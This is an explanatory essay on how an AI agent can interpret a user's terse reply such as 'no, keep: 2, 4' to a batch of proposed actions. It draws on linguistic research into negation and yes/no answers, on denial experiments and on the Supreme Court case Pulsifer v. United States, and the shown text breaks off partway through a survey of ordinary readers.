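# When a user answers a list of proposed actions with "no, keep:" and a few items: what the negation covers and what an agent should do

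## The reply and its four readings

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses software tools to carry out tasks such as deleting files, sending email, or changing records in a company database. Some of these actions are hard to undo, so many agents ask the user before they act, and they often ask about several actions at once to avoid a long run of questions. The user usually types a short answer. A plain "yes" or "no" causes little trouble, but a "no" followed by a few of the items can be hard to interpret.

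Suppose an agent clearing out a folder lists files numbered 1 to 6 and asks, "Shall I delete these six files?" The user replies, "no, keep: 2, 4". The reply has four readings.

| Reading | What the user means | Deletions that may run now | Status of files 1, 3, 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse-all | Delete nothing, and certainly not 2 and 4 | none | deletion refused |
| Exception | Spare 2 and 4, delete the others | 1, 3, 5, 6 | deletion approved |
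| Open | Spare 2 and 4; no decision yet on the others | none yet | undecided |
| Selection | Keep deletions 2 and 4 in the plan, drop the other deletions | 2, 4 | deletion dropped |

Under the exception and selection readings, the user approves opposite sets of deletions, so an agent that confuses the two gets all six files wrong. If the user meant the selection and the agent acts on the exception, it deletes four files it should have kept and keeps the two it should have deleted. The reverse mistake destroys fewer files, but they are the two the user named. Confusing refuse-all with open matters less, because the agent deletes nothing under either reading. The only difference is whether it may raise the other four files again.

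The six proposed deletions form a *batch*, a set of actions that an agent proposes together and asks the user to approve. Files 2 and 4 are the *named items*. The *remainder* is everything in the batch that the reply does not mention, here files 1, 3, 5 and 6. Agents use batches because people tire of confirming things. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test environment with simulated users, distinguishes users who want to confirm every action, users who want no confirmation, and users who prefer one confirmation for a group of related actions.

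How the agent reads the reply determines which actions it may run under the standard proposed in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). For each claim an action rests on, the agent must have seen that the claim holds, have the user's answer on it, or disclose it while the action can still be undone. Other safeguards are unlikely to catch a misreading. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, 2026) describes a business application in live use that can hold sensitive workflows until a person confirms or cancels them. In 25 trials with some of the safety layers switched off, two changes to the wrong record got past the application's own checks because the user had permission to make them and the requests were well formed. Deleting file 2 is also a permitted, well-formed action, whatever the user meant by "keep".

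Three separate things make the reply ambiguous: what "no" responds to, what "keep" applies to, and what the user's silence about the remainder means.

### What "no" responds to

The reply leaves out nearly all of its content. Linguists call such a reply a *fragment*: it is not a full sentence, and it takes what is missing from its *antecedent*, the earlier question or proposal that it responds to. Dragone (2015), in *Non-Sentential Utterances in Dialogue*, gives the example of "Where did Paul go?" answered by "To his apartment", which anyone understands as "Paul went to his apartment". Fragments are common. Dragone cites a count that puts them at about a tenth of all utterances in the conversations of the British National Corpus, and another estimate of a fifth. (On a stricter definition, an utterance without an overt predicate, only the "no" would qualify, since "keep" is a verb. But "keep: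 2, 4" means nothing either until someone looks up the agent's list.)

Dragone uses a taxonomy with two kinds of rejection, and the six-file reply could be either. A plain rejection turns the question down, as when "No, not yet" answers "Right, are we ready?" A helpful rejection corrects one piece of what the other person said and keeps the rest. When "Three" answers "Right disk number four?", there is still a right disk, but it has a different number. Read as a plain rejection, "no, keep: 2, 4" turns down the agent's whole proposal, while read as a correction, it may leave the proposal in place with two files taken out.

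*Propositional discourse referents and anaphora in dialogue* (Krifka, 2025) proposes that a yes-or-no question introduces a proposition into the conversation, and that "no" refers to that proposition and asserts its negation. "No" can be ambiguous when more than one proposition is available. A negative sentence introduces two, the negated proposition and the plain one inside it, so a "no" to "You don't need these files?" is ambiguous even before the user adds any numbers. "No" can also refer to a proposition from an earlier sentence. If the agent wrote "These all look unused" just above its question, the user may mean that some of the files are in use and that the agent should keep 2 and 4.

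The agent's question is also a proposal, and a "no" to a proposal means something different from a "no" to a statement. Walker (1996), in *Inferring Acceptance and Rejection in Dialogue by Default Rules of Inference*, adopts an older distinction between denial ("Pigs can fly", "No, you idiot, pigs can't fly!") and refusal ("Come and play ball with me", "No, I don't want to"). The user with six files is refusing, but may be refusing either each deletion or the set as proposed.

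Linguists would treat this last point as a question about the *scope of negation*. *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models* (Kletz, Candito and Amsili, 2024) defines the scope within a sentence as the area whose truth value the negative word reverses. Grammar usually determines the scope, but not always. The paper's example, "Kim did not go to the party because Bob was there", can mean that Kim stayed away because of Bob, or that Kim went for some other reason. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) adds that whatever the negation does not affect lies outside the scope. For a reply in a dialogue, the definition has to include the previous turn, so the scope is the part of what someone said or proposed that a word such as "no" or "not" reverses. In the six-file case, that part can be every deletion or only the claim that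 all six files should be deleted.

### "Not A and B"

The same ambiguity has a well-studied form with two items. "Mary didn't take hockey and algebra" can mean that Mary took neither subject, or only that Mary did not take both. Szabolcsi and Haddican (2004), in *Conjunction Meets Negation*, call these the "neither" and "not both" readings. Put files in place of school subjects and let the user write "don't delete 1 and 2". Whether an outcome complies then depends on the reading:

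| Agent deletes file 1 (A) | Agent deletes file 2 (B) | Complies on the neither reading | Complies on the not-both reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | no |
| yes | no | no | yes |
| no | yes | no | yes |
| no | no | yes | yes |

In symbols, the neither reading is ¬A ∧ ¬B, and the not-both reading is ¬(A ∧ B), which is equivalent to ¬A ∨ ¬B. Of the four possible outcomes, the neither reading allows one and the not-both reading allows three. The gap widens quickly as the list grows. With six files, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations of deleted and kept files, and "none of the six" allows one of them while "not all six" allows 63.

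"Not all six" is therefore a very weak instruction, because it rules out only the plan as proposed and leaves the other 63 outcomes open. A user who means only this has not approved any particular deletion. To reach the exception reading, the agent would also have to assume that the user objects only to deleting files 2 and 4.

In speech, stress helps to separate the two readings. Most of the American English speakers whom Szabolcsi and Haddican consulted took "Mary didn't take hockey AND algebra", with stress on "and", to mean "not both". Without the stress, they either took the sentence to mean "neither" or found it odd. A typed reply doesn't show stress unless the user uses capitals.

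Context also affects which reading people choose. The "neither" reading comes easily when the items go together, as in "He didn't bring the map and the compass", or when the speaker gives a complete list of exceptions, as in "Of the courses on the list, Mary didn't take hockey and algebra". A user who writes "don't delete 2 and 4" under a numbered batch is giving such a list, so they almost certainly want to keep both files. In Hungarian, the equivalent of "not A and B" has only the "neither" reading, whereas English seems to have no strong default. *Default biases in the interpretation of English negation, conjunction, and disjunction* found no lean towards "not both" in an experiment with 149 participants, and the corpus counts in *Scope Ambiguity Resolution of Negated Connectives in English Corpora* (Wells, Waldon and Schneider, 2025) fit that result.

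The agent's question contains no "and", but it does contain a plural, "these six files", and plurals under negation behave much like the "neither" reading. "He didn't see the girls" means that he saw none of them, not that he missed one or two. Similarly, "no" to "Shall I delete these six files?" would mean "delete none of them". This is probably the best linguistic argument for refuse-all. But the rest of the reply counts against it, because the user has little reason to single out two files if none of the six may be deleted. To defend refuse-all, one has to suppose that the user named 2 and 4 to emphasize that they matter most. People do talk that way, though perhaps not often when typing numbers.

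### What the user wants to keep

The "2" in the reply can refer to either a file or an item in the agent's plan, because the agent used one set of numbers for both. Keeping 2 could therefore mean leaving the file on the disk, or leaving the item in the plan, in which case the agent deletes the file.

When the proposed actions are deletions, "keep" is much more likely to mean "don't delete", because "keep" is the everyday opposite of "delete". This is why the selection reading looks far-fetched in the six-file case. That reading is more plausible for other actions. If the agent had asked "Shall I send these six emails?", then "no, keep: 2, 4" would most naturally mean that the agent should send only emails 2 and 4. Similarly, if it had proposed six edits to a document, the user would be keeping the listed edits. So an agent cannot assume that "keep" always has the same meaning, and it may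 need to apply both senses to a single reply when a batch mixes deletions with edits.

### Silence about the other four

The user has not mentioned files 1, 3, 5 and 6. Walker describes two inferences that people tend to make from such silence. In a joint task, people expect each other to voice disagreement as soon as they can, so a speaker who hears no objection may infer acceptance. By this inference, a user who objects to deleting 2 and 4 has accepted the other four deletions. People also draw inferences from what a partial answer leaves out. If someone asks whether the new student is brilliant and imaginative, the answer "He's imaginative" suggests that he is not brilliant. Likewise, if 2 and 4 are the part of the plan that the user affirms, the user has rejected the other four deletions.

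The same silence supports the exception reading when "keep" is about files and the selection reading when it is about actions. Walker treats both inferences as defaults, which other evidence can override. The "no" that begins this reply is such evidence, because it may already be an objection to all six. Walker's dialogues were also mostly calls to a radio programme about personal finance, where callers would immediately correct a host who guessed wrong. If an agent guesses wrong and deletes a file, the correction may come too late. An agent that draws neither inference is left with the open reading, in which 2 and 4 stay and the others still need an answer.

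### Small changes to the reply

A word or two more, or fewer, can remove most of the ambiguity.

| Reply | Effect of the change | Deletions that may run now |
|---|---|---|
| "yes, but keep 2, 4" | "Yes" accepts the batch and "but" takes two files out of it | 1, 3, 5, 6 |
| "no, keep 2, 4 and delete the rest" | The user decides the remainder, and "delete" next to "keep" shows that "keep" is about files | 1, 3, 5, 6 |
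| "keep 2, 4" | Refuse-all loses its main support; the other three readings remain | 1, 3, 5, 6, or none yet, or 2, 4 |
| "no" | No named items, so no "keep" to interpret | none |

The replies in the top two rows begin with opposite words but lead to the same four deletions, so the opening word is a poor guide to what the user has approved. In "No, keep 2, 4 and delete the rest", the user rejects the plan as worded but approves most of it. An agent can safely act on the bare "no" by running nothing, but it still doesn't know whether the user dislikes the whole idea or would accept a shorter list.

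The meaning also depends on punctuation. Without the comma after "no" and the colon after "keep", the original reply becomes "no keep 2, 4", which can be read as a hurried "don't keep 2, 4". The negation then applies to "keep", and files 2 and 4 are the ones to delete.

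## What "no" denies: experiments with one statement and with two

"No" has no content of its own. Roelofsen (2013) notes that "yes" and "no" sound wrong when they don't respond to anything, and that neither can answer "Who left?", because that question contains nothing to affirm or deny. If an agent asked "Which of these six files should I delete?" and the user typed "no", most people would guess that the user meant "none of them", but they would have to supply a proposal that the agent never made.

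More often, a sentence contains several claims that a "no" could deny. Goodhue and Wagner, in *Intonation, yes and no*, give the example "I know Mary believes John is home". A listener can answer "No, he isn't", "No, she doesn't" or "No, you don't", and each "no" rejects a different claim. Agents often write sentences like this. If an agent writes "I think you wanted these six files gone. Shall I delete them?", the user's "no" may only be correcting the agent's memory of what the user wanted.

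Goodhue and Wagner suggest that relevance helps narrow down which statement "no" denies. "Jane hopes that Peter wrote a thank-you note" is hard to answer with "No, he didn't", because the sentence is about Jane's hopes. "I hope that Peter wrote a thank-you note" is easier to answer that way, because the speaker is indirectly asking about the note. By this standard, the deletion in the agent's message is the best candidate for what "no" denies, because the agent needs the user to decide on it. A problem remains when the agent's question contains "not".

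### Two theories of "yes" and "no"

After "Is Jane coming?", "yes" can only mean that she is and "no" can only mean that she isn't. After "Is Jane not coming?", English speakers accept all four combinations: "Yes, she is", "No, she is", "Yes, she isn't" and "No, she isn't". Linguists disagree about why.

Krifka has argued since 2013 that the cause is the negative question, which raises two propositions where a positive question raises only one. "Yes" can assert either proposition and "no" can deny either, which gives the four combinations. The word "that" can also refer to either one. If someone says "You didn't win the jackpot", the listener can answer "I expected that", meaning the loss, or "I didn't expect that", meaning a win.

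Krifka also explains why some combinations sound better than others, proposing that people prefer to pick up the more prominent proposition and prefer not to disagree. The positive proposition is normally the prominent one, since people mostly deny things someone has already brought up. "No" therefore most easily means "she isn't coming", because this denies the prominent proposition and agrees with the other speaker. "No, she is" should sound worst, because it goes against both preferences. Context can change which proposition is prominent. If the topic is which mountains a climber did *not* climb, "yes" after "He did not climb Cotopaxi" should naturally mean that he didn't.

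In *Polarity particle responses as a window onto the interpretation of questions*, Roelofsen and Farkas (2015) trace the cause to the words themselves, each of which can do two jobs. "Yes" can mark an answer as positive or as agreeing with what came before, and "no" can mark an answer as negative or as reversing what came before. After a positive question, an answer that agrees is also positive, so the jobs coincide. After a negative question, an answer that agrees is negative, so either word can fit. "She isn't coming" calls for "no" because it is negative and for "yes" because it agrees.

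To explain preferences, Roelofsen and Farkas assume that speakers have more need to signal the less ordinary features of an answer. Being negative is less ordinary than agreeing, so in reply to "She isn't coming", speakers should prefer "No, she isn't" to "Yes, she isn't". If the answer means "she is coming", they should prefer "yes" and "no" about equally. These predictions don't depend on the wider conversation.

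Both theories give the same four results for an agent that asks "Shall I not delete these files?"

| Reply | Result for the files | If the word picks up a proposition | If the word marks the type of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | deleted | asserts "delete" | the answer is positive |
| "yes" | kept | asserts "not delete" | the answer agrees |
| "no" | kept | denies "delete" | the answer is negative |
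| "no" | deleted | denies "not delete" | the answer reverses |

### German: speakers who disagree about "nein"

German has "ja" (yes), "nein" (no) and "doch", which speakers use to contradict a negative statement. Claus, Meijer and colleagues (2017), in *Puzzling response particles*, tested both theories on German in four experiments with students in Berlin. The students read a short scene, a statement such as "The gardener hasn't sown the lawn yet" and a reply to it, then rated the reply from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good). To test for the effect of context that Krifka predicts, the researchers varied whether the characters in the scene were discussing what the gardener had already done or what the gardener hadn't done yet.

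For positive statements, the 48 participants' median rating was 7 for the right word and 1 for the wrong word. Their ratings for negative statements were less clear-cut.

| Reply to a negative statement | Participants | "ja" | "nein" | "doch" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees, with a full sentence | 48 | 6 to 7 | 5 | not tested |
| Agrees, one word only | 24 | 7 | 4 | not tested |
| Contradicts, with a full sentence | 48 | 2 | 6 | not tested |
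| Contradicts, with "doch" included | 36 | 1 | 3.5 to 4 | 7 |

Roelofsen and Farkas's theory predicts that people will prefer "nein" for agreeing with a negative statement, and Krifka's predicts the same unless the context is negative. The participants preferred "ja", whatever the topic of the scene.

Participants also differed in ways the averages don't show. When the reply agreed and included a full sentence, 31 of the 48 participants rated "ja" higher, 11 rated "nein" higher, and six showed no difference. With one-word replies, the split was 17 to 7. Region, age, gender and handedness did not explain the difference in preference. *Particle responses to negated assertions*, an earlier report on this work by Meijer, Claus and colleagues, compared the two groups' ratings of "nein" as a one-word contradiction. People who preferred "ja" for agreeing gave it an average of 4.49 out of 7, while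 those who preferred "nein" for agreeing gave it 2.01. So some Germans find a bare "nein" a passable way to contradict a negative statement, while others find it a poor one.

Both theories can fit these results with some changes. Claus and colleagues suggest that the negative proposition may be the prominent one, or that speakers may care more about marking agreement than about marking polarity. Farkas and Roelofsen (2019), in *Polarity particles revisited*, then worked out in detail how their own theory could fit the German data. A theory adjusted to known results gets little support from them, so the German experiments don't settle where the ambiguity comes from. For an agent, the split between speakers matters more. Two users can type the same word after the same negative sentence and mean opposite things, and an agent could not have told which user it had from anything the researchers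 recorded about their participants.

### English: what listeners hear

In Goodhue and Wagner's first experiment, participants read a story, heard a question such as "Are you not coming to the presentation?", spoke a scripted answer and rated how natural it was from 1 to 5. The analysis covered 1,472 answers from 23 people. Participants found "Yes, I'm coming", "No, I'm coming" and "No, I'm not coming" natural after negative questions. They rated "Yes, I'm not coming" lower, with a median of 3.

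Another 33 participants had to answer "You're not coming to the presentation?" with a single word. They found this less natural when they meant "I am coming" than when they meant "I'm not". Speakers seem to know that a one-word contradiction is risky, and they would rather add a clause.

Another experiment tested what listeners understand. Twenty-five people took part, and the researchers dropped one who finished less than half of the trials. Participants read a story that left open whether a character called Taylor would attend a presentation, then heard a colleague ask "Are you not coming to the presentation?" and Taylor answer with one word. They then judged whether Taylor was coming. They took "yes" to mean "coming" in 53% of trials and "no" to mean "coming" in 30%.

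Intonation mattered more than the choice of word. English speakers who contradict someone often use a tune that starts high, drops, and rises at the end. Listeners took a word with this tune to mean "coming" in 65% of trials, against 26% for a word with a plain falling tune. Together, these percentages imply that about 40% of the trials used the contradicting tune, but speakers in the production experiments used it in only 17% of their answers. The 53% and 30% are therefore probably higher than they would be in ordinary speech. With the plain falling tune, listeners took even "yes" to mean "coming" less than half the time.

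A typed answer has no intonation, but readers may imagine one. Goodhue and Wagner use this to explain why their results differ from those of an older written test by Kramer and Rawlins, in which people mostly judged a bare "yes" false when the positive answer was true. Those people may have silently read "no" with a contradicting intonation and "yes" without it.

The English results don't clearly favor either theory. The ratings fit Roelofsen and Farkas's theory, since speakers found "yes" and "no" equally natural for contradicting a negative question, but the listening results fit Krifka's better, since listeners were more likely to take "yes" than "no" as positive. A last experiment, with 12 participants and 768 ratings, found no effect of the earlier conversation. This counts against Krifka's theory, though Goodhue and Wagner say the experiment may have been too small to detect an effect.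 The mismatch between speakers and listeners is a problem for any dialogue, because a word can seem natural to the writer and still mislead the reader.

### "Shall I not delete these?" and "Should I leave these alone?"

Suppose the listening results carried over to an agent that asks "Shall I not delete these?" A reader would then take a bare "no" to mean "keep them" about 70% of the time and "delete them" about 30% of the time, and a bare "yes" would be close to a coin toss. The real figures could be quite different. The participants heard the answers aloud, and they were judging a fact about Taylor's plans, whereas a user who answers an agent is giving or withholding permission. But the agent would need much better odds than these before deleting anything. (The language model that reads the answer may also have trouble with negative questions.)

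The position of "not" in a question can change what "yes" means. Goodhue and Wagner note that "Isn't Jane coming?" works like a positive question in American English, so "yes" can only mean that she is coming. If an agent asks "Shouldn't I delete these?", "yes" would therefore mean "delete them". If it asks "Should I not delete these?", "yes" could mean either "delete them" or "don't delete them". Few users skimming an agent's message will notice the difference.

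"Should I leave these alone?" contains no "not", so by the grammar "yes" should keep the files and "no" should not. The danger is that, if the conversation has been about deleting files, a user may answer the question they expected, "Shall I delete these?", and type "no" to protect the files.

Goodhue and Wagner found a slight sign of something similar. Their stories all suggested that the person wasn't coming. After the positive question "Are you coming?", participants rated "No, I am" as unnatural, but less so than "Yes, I'm not". The researchers suspect that people can use "no" to respond to a doubt that the questioner implies but doesn't state. Users may likewise use it to respond to a deletion that the agent obviously has in mind.

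The agent's wording also changes how the longer reply "no, keep: 2, 4" comes across.

| Agent's question | What "no" rejects if the user answers the question as worded | What the whole reply then suggests |
|---|---|---|
| "Shall I delete these six files?" | deleting the six | spare 2 and 4; the others are unclear |
| "Should I leave these six files alone?" | leaving the six alone | spare 2 and 4, delete the others |
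| "Shall I not delete these six files?" | deleting the six, or not deleting them | either of the above |

After "Should I leave these six files alone?", the exception reading is the natural one. The user seems to mean that the agent should leave only 2 and 4 alone, not all six. The same reply gives that reading much less support after "Shall I delete these six files?", so an agent needs the exact wording of its question to interpret the reply fully.

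### Denying "A and B"

A batch adds a further difficulty because the user is denying several things at once. Khemlani, Orenes and Johnson-Laird (2014) studied the simplest case, the denial of two things, in *The negations of conjunctions, conditionals, and disjunctions*. In preliminary tests, people without training in logic did badly when asked to "negate" a sentence, and they performed almost at chance when asked to list what the negation made impossible. The researchers therefore asked about denials, which people understood better.

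In the first experiment, 22 people read that Bob had denied a claim of the form "A and B", for example that his shirt was yellow and his pants were blue. They then picked every outcome that was still possible from a list of four: the claim was true of both garments, only the shirt, only the pants, or neither. The denial rules out only the first outcome, so the other three remain possible. Only 18%, four people, picked exactly those three. Another 45% picked only "neither". When Bob denied "A or B", which leaves only "neither", 86% answered correctly.

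In the second experiment, 21 other people wrote the denial themselves. They saw sentences such as "Mary likes espresso and she enjoys biscotti" and answered each with a full sentence beginning with "No". The researchers counted an answer as correct if it had the form "not A or not B".

| Denial of "A and B" | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| No, not A and not B | 66% |
| No, A and not B | 9% |
| No, not A | 8% |
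| No, not B | 6% |
| Other errors | 11% |
| No, not A or not B (correct) | 0% |

For "A or B", 67% of the answers were correct.

Khemlani and colleagues explain the results with a theory of *mental models*, in which people understand a sentence by imagining the situations that would make it true. To deny "A and B", they first imagine that both parts are false and check that this conflicts with the original sentence. They should then consider the two situations in which only one part is false, but many people stop before doing so. Stopping early does no harm with "A or B", because it is false only when both parts are false.

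A rival theory holds that people apply formal rules of logic. It predicts the opposite order of difficulty, because getting from "not (A and B)" to "not A or not B" takes one rule, whereas the denial of "A or B" takes three steps. The participants' errors clearly support the mental model theory over this version of the rule theory.

The 0% counts "Mary doesn't like espresso" as wrong, though it is a good denial if the speaker knows it to be true. Khemlani and colleagues answer that their participants knew nothing about Mary, and that the score for "A and B" would rise only to 14% even if these answers counted as correct. That is fair as a point about logic, but people who deny something in real life usually know which part is wrong and rarely have a reason to say "not A or not B". The experiment shows what people write when they have no facts to go on. The first experiment is better evidence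 about how people understand a denial, but each person gave only one answer to each kind of sentence.

There is also less evidence than the number of papers suggests, because *Negating compound sentences*, a 2012 conference paper by the same researchers, describes the same two experiments as the 2014 paper. It gives 89% instead of 86% for the denied "A or B", but 89% is impossible with 22 people giving one answer each; 19 of 22 is 86%. The 2014 paper does cite separate studies by Macbeth and colleagues that found the same pattern when people chose between equivalent sentences.

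The results suggest that many people would take a bare "no" to "Shall I delete these six files?" to mean "delete none of them". This agrees with the earlier experiment that found no lean towards "not both" in English. (When "not" comes directly before a written list, as in some statutes, even courts have disagreed about its reach.) A careful reader can go through the remaining outcomes one at a time when there are two items, but with six files there are 63, too many for anyone to imagine them all.

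The rarer answers in the second experiment look more like "no, keep: 2, 4". "No, Mary likes espresso but she doesn't enjoy biscotti" rejects one part and confirms the other, while "No, she doesn't enjoy biscotti" rejects the same part without mentioning the other. The reply from the user with six files is like the second answer, because it objects to two deletions and doesn't mention the remaining four.

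Khemlani and colleagues define denial as correcting assertions, not responding to questions or requests. All of these results are therefore limited as a guide to the user with six files, who is refusing a request.

### Refusing a package without refusing its parts

Philosophers of language distinguish between rejecting a claim and asserting that it is false. If someone says "It will rain on Saturday" and a friend answers "No, it might stay dry", the friend has rejected the forecast without predicting a dry Saturday. Incurvati and Schlöder call this *weak rejection* in their 2017 paper of that title. The speaker declines to accept the claim and may have no firm view about what is true.

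Weak rejection fits a batch of proposed actions well. Farkas and Roelofsen (2011), in *Polarity particles in an inquisitive discourse model*, treat both statements and yes-or-no questions as proposals to add something to what the speakers jointly accept. "No" then turns the proposal down. A user who turns down a proposal to delete all six files isn't committed to a view about any single file.

Rejecting the plan only for now commits the user to even less than the not-both reading does. "Not all six" rules out one of the 64 possible outcomes, but a rejection for now rules out none, because the user may want to look through the folder first and may then approve all six deletions.

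People can even be willing to approve every part of a plan and still refuse the whole. Suppose a user is 95% sure of each file, independently of the others, that it is safe to delete, and says yes to anything above 90%. Asked about the files one at a time, this user approves all six deletions. The chance that all six are safe is only 0.95⁶, or about 74%, so the user refuses the batch. (The total risk is the same either way, so the user isn't being consistent. But people do judge small risks one by one, and an agent has to work with the answers they give.)

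On this argument, a "no" to the batch doesn't show that the user forbids every deletion or that they accept any of them. The agent may therefore be able to raise some of the deletions again, but any approval of the other four has to come from elsewhere in the reply or the conversation.

Someone might object that the user's opinion of the parts is irrelevant, because a refused request normally authorises nothing. If a colleague asks to borrow a car and a bicycle and the owner says "no", the colleague can't take the bicycle, even if the owner objected only to lending both. Similarly, if the user's "no" rejects the request to delete six files, the agent has no permission to delete any of them, whatever the user thinks about file 1.

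This objection is right, and it is compatible with weak rejection because weak rejection concerns what the user believes or has decided about each file, while the rule about refused requests concerns what the agent may do. An agent needs a "yes" before it acts, not just the absence of a firm "no". Together, the two points favour the open reading over the exception reading, so the agent keeps files 2 and 4 and waits for the user's approval before deleting the other four.

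The same reasoning applies when an agent asks, "Should I leave these alone?" A bare "no" rejects the proposal to do nothing, but it doesn't approve any particular deletion, even if the user answered the question exactly as the agent worded it.

The rest of the reply can weaken this conclusion by showing that the "no" was never a refusal of the whole request. Krifka observes that after "Bill has a car" and the answer "No", nobody can continue with "It is black", because the rejection leaves no car to talk about. Suppose an agent asks "Shall I write six summaries?" and the user replies "no, keep: 2, 4". No summaries exist yet, so the user can only be keeping items in the plan, and the "no" must have left part of the plan in place. Deletions give no such clue, because files 2 and 4 exist whether or not the agent's plan goes ahead.

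The other is that the agent may already have had permission. If the user began with "Clear out this folder, but check with me first", the user had already asked for the deletions, and the agent was only checking the details. "No, keep: 2, 4" then looks more like a correction to a job the user still wants done, which makes the exception reading much more plausible. It still isn't certain, because the user asked for the check so that they could stop the deletions. If the agent came up with the idea itself, there is no earlier instruction, so any approval would have to come from the reply.

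## One "not" before a list: Pulsifer v. United States

In "don't delete 2 and 4", the negation comes directly before a list, and the reader has to work out how it applies to the items. U.S. courts disagreed for years about a law with this structure. The federal appeals courts split four to three before the Supreme Court settled the question by six votes to three in *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024).

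Mark Pulsifer pleaded guilty in 2020 to distributing at least 50 grams of methamphetamine and faced a mandatory minimum of 15 years in prison. Under a "safety valve" in federal law, a judge may ignore such a minimum if the defendant meets five conditions. One of them concerns the defendant's criminal record, which federal guidelines measure in points. An earlier sentence of less than 60 days adds one point, a sentence of 60 days to 13 months adds two, and a longer one adds three. Since 2018, a defendant has met this condition if he or she "does not have":

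- (A) more than 4 points, leaving out points from 1-point offenses;
- (B) a prior 3-point offense; and
- (C) a prior 2-point violent offense.

Pulsifer had two prior 3-point offenses, totaling 6 points, so he had A and B but not C. The government argued that he didn't qualify because a defendant must lack each of the three. Pulsifer argued that only having all three disqualifies a defendant.

These are the neither and not-both readings again, with a third item added. The table shows how each would treat five criminal records.

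| Prior offenses | Has A | Has B | Has C | Meets the condition, government's reading | Meets the condition, Pulsifer's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two 3-point offenses (Pulsifer) | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| One 3-point, one 2-point violent | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Five violent 3-point offenses | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Three non-violent 2-point offenses | yes | no | no | no | yes |
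| One non-violent 2-point offense | no | no | no | yes | yes |

### Why grammar didn't settle the case

Justice Elena Kagan, who wrote the majority opinion, accepted that both readings were grammatical. Pulsifer read the law as if it had parentheses, "does not have (A, B, and C)", so that a judge asks whether the defendant has all three items. The government applied "does not have" to each item separately. Verbs often apply to lists this way, as in "I bought a novel, a memoir, and a travel guide", which is short for saying "bought" before each item.

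Pulsifer's lawyers replied that negative sentences are different, because "don't drink and drive" forbids only the combination. Kagan answered with negative sentences that rule out each item separately. Someone who says "I'm not free on Saturday and Sunday" is probably busy on both days. If a hospital tells a patient "don't eat, drink, and smoke" before a procedure, the patient can't eat and drink even if they don't smoke, as Pulsifer's lawyer agreed.

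Readers interpret these examples differently because of what they know about the things in each list. Drinking and driving are usually dangerous only together, but either food or drink alone can cause trouble before surgery.

Kagan also doubted that "or" would have prevented the dispute. If a chef buys broccoli when the supplier "does not have spinach, eggplant, or cauliflower", all three have probably run out. If the chef places an order when the restaurant "does not have meat, produce, or bread", one missing item is probably enough. The majority therefore turned from the grammar of the list to its contents.

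### Three plus two is more than four

The majority's main argument is that Pulsifer's reading makes item A redundant, and courts presume that legislators don't write provisions that have no effect. A defendant with a 3-point offense (B) and a 2-point violent offense (C) has at least 5 points, which is more than 4, and so has A as well. If the law excluded only defendants with all three, as Pulsifer argued, Congress could have left out A without changing the result for anyone. On the government's reading, A matters because it excludes people such as a defendant with three non-violent 2-point offenses, who has neither B nor C.

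Pulsifer replied that a defendant can have B and C without A, because the guidelines leave some old convictions out of the total. Suppose a defendant finished a three-year sentence 20 years ago and has a recent 2-point violent offense, for a total of only 2 points. If the old conviction is still a "3-point offense", this defendant has B and C but not A, and meets the condition on Pulsifer's reading only because A is in the law. Kagan answered that an offense is a 3-point offense only if it adds three points to the total. The old conviction adds none, so it is a 0-point offense and the defendant doesn't have B.

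The majority also argued that Pulsifer's reading would treat defendants unfairly. It denies relief to someone with 5 points from one 3-point offense and one 2-point violent offense, but allows it for someone with 15 points from five violent 3-point offenses, who lacks C only because all five were too serious to be 2-point offenses. Kagan thought Congress could not have wanted a test of criminal records to sort people that way.

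Pulsifer also invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real doubt about a criminal law in the defendant's favor. The majority found no such doubt, because only one of the two grammatical readings was plausible in context.

### Justice Gorsuch's dissent

Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought an ordinary reader would side with Pulsifer. Kagan had quoted a children's book in which a caterpillar "ate through" a long list of foods, where the verb applies to each food separately. Gorsuch made the example more like the law. In his version, the caterpillar stays a caterpillar if it does not eat one sausage, one cupcake, and one slice of watermelon. He suspected that most readers would expect it to change only after eating all three.

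The dissent's best evidence comes from the rest of the safety valve. In three of the other conditions, Congress used "or" where a single fact is enough to disqualify someone. For example, the defendant must not have been "an organizer, leader, manager, or supervisor" in the crime. In the same condition, Congress wrote "was not" twice to make the negative apply to both parts. Kagan replied that Congress wrote those conditions in 1994 and the disputed one in 2018, so the wording might not match perfectly. Gorsuch found it hard to believe that Congress hadn't read the rest of the provision it was amending. The government had also weakened its case by first arguing in the lower courts that "and" meant "or", and by admitting that Pulsifer's reading was the most natural one.

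Gorsuch also rejected the arithmetic. In his account, a judge first assigns points to each offense and then decides which of them count towards the total. An old conviction can therefore be a 3-point offense and still add nothing, which gives item A some work to do. As for fairness, Gorsuch pointed out that the government's reading has odd results too. A non-violent offender with a past sentence of exactly 13 months can still qualify, while one day more rules the offender out. A dangerous defendant would also have to meet the other four conditions, and the judge could still impose a long sentence. (Some lower courts had read "2-point violent offense" to include violent offenses worth more than two points. That would exclude the defendant with 15 points on Pulsifer's reading as well, but Pulsifer hadn't argued for it.)

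The choice between the two readings affected thousands of people. Gorsuch cited a US Sentencing Commission estimate that about 66% of drug offenders would be eligible for relief under Pulsifer's reading and about 44% under the government's.

Much depends on the technical dispute about old convictions. If Kagan is right about them, item A is useless on Pulsifer's reading, which is a strong reason to reject that reading. If Gorsuch is right, the fairness argument has to outweigh the repeated "or", and the case is much closer.

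### What ordinary readers choose

While the case was pending in 2023, Tobia, Egbert and Lee, in *Triangulating Ordinary Meaning*, tested how people without legal training read such a list. They recruited 500 US residents online and kept the 367 who passed all the attention and comprehension checks. One group saw 15 cards showing every combination of a cat, a dog, an elephant and a turtle, and had to select every card that met a condition such as "This card does not have a cat, dog, and elephant." Someone who takes this to mean "none of the three" should select only the card with the turtle alone, while someone who takes it to mean "not all three together" should select 13 cards. Another group did the same task with a knife, a fork, a plate and shoes.

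With "and", 50% of participants selected the 13 cards, 38% selected the single card and 12% did something else. The difference between 50% and 38% was not statistically significant. With "or", as in "does not have a cat, dog, or elephant", every participant selected the single card.

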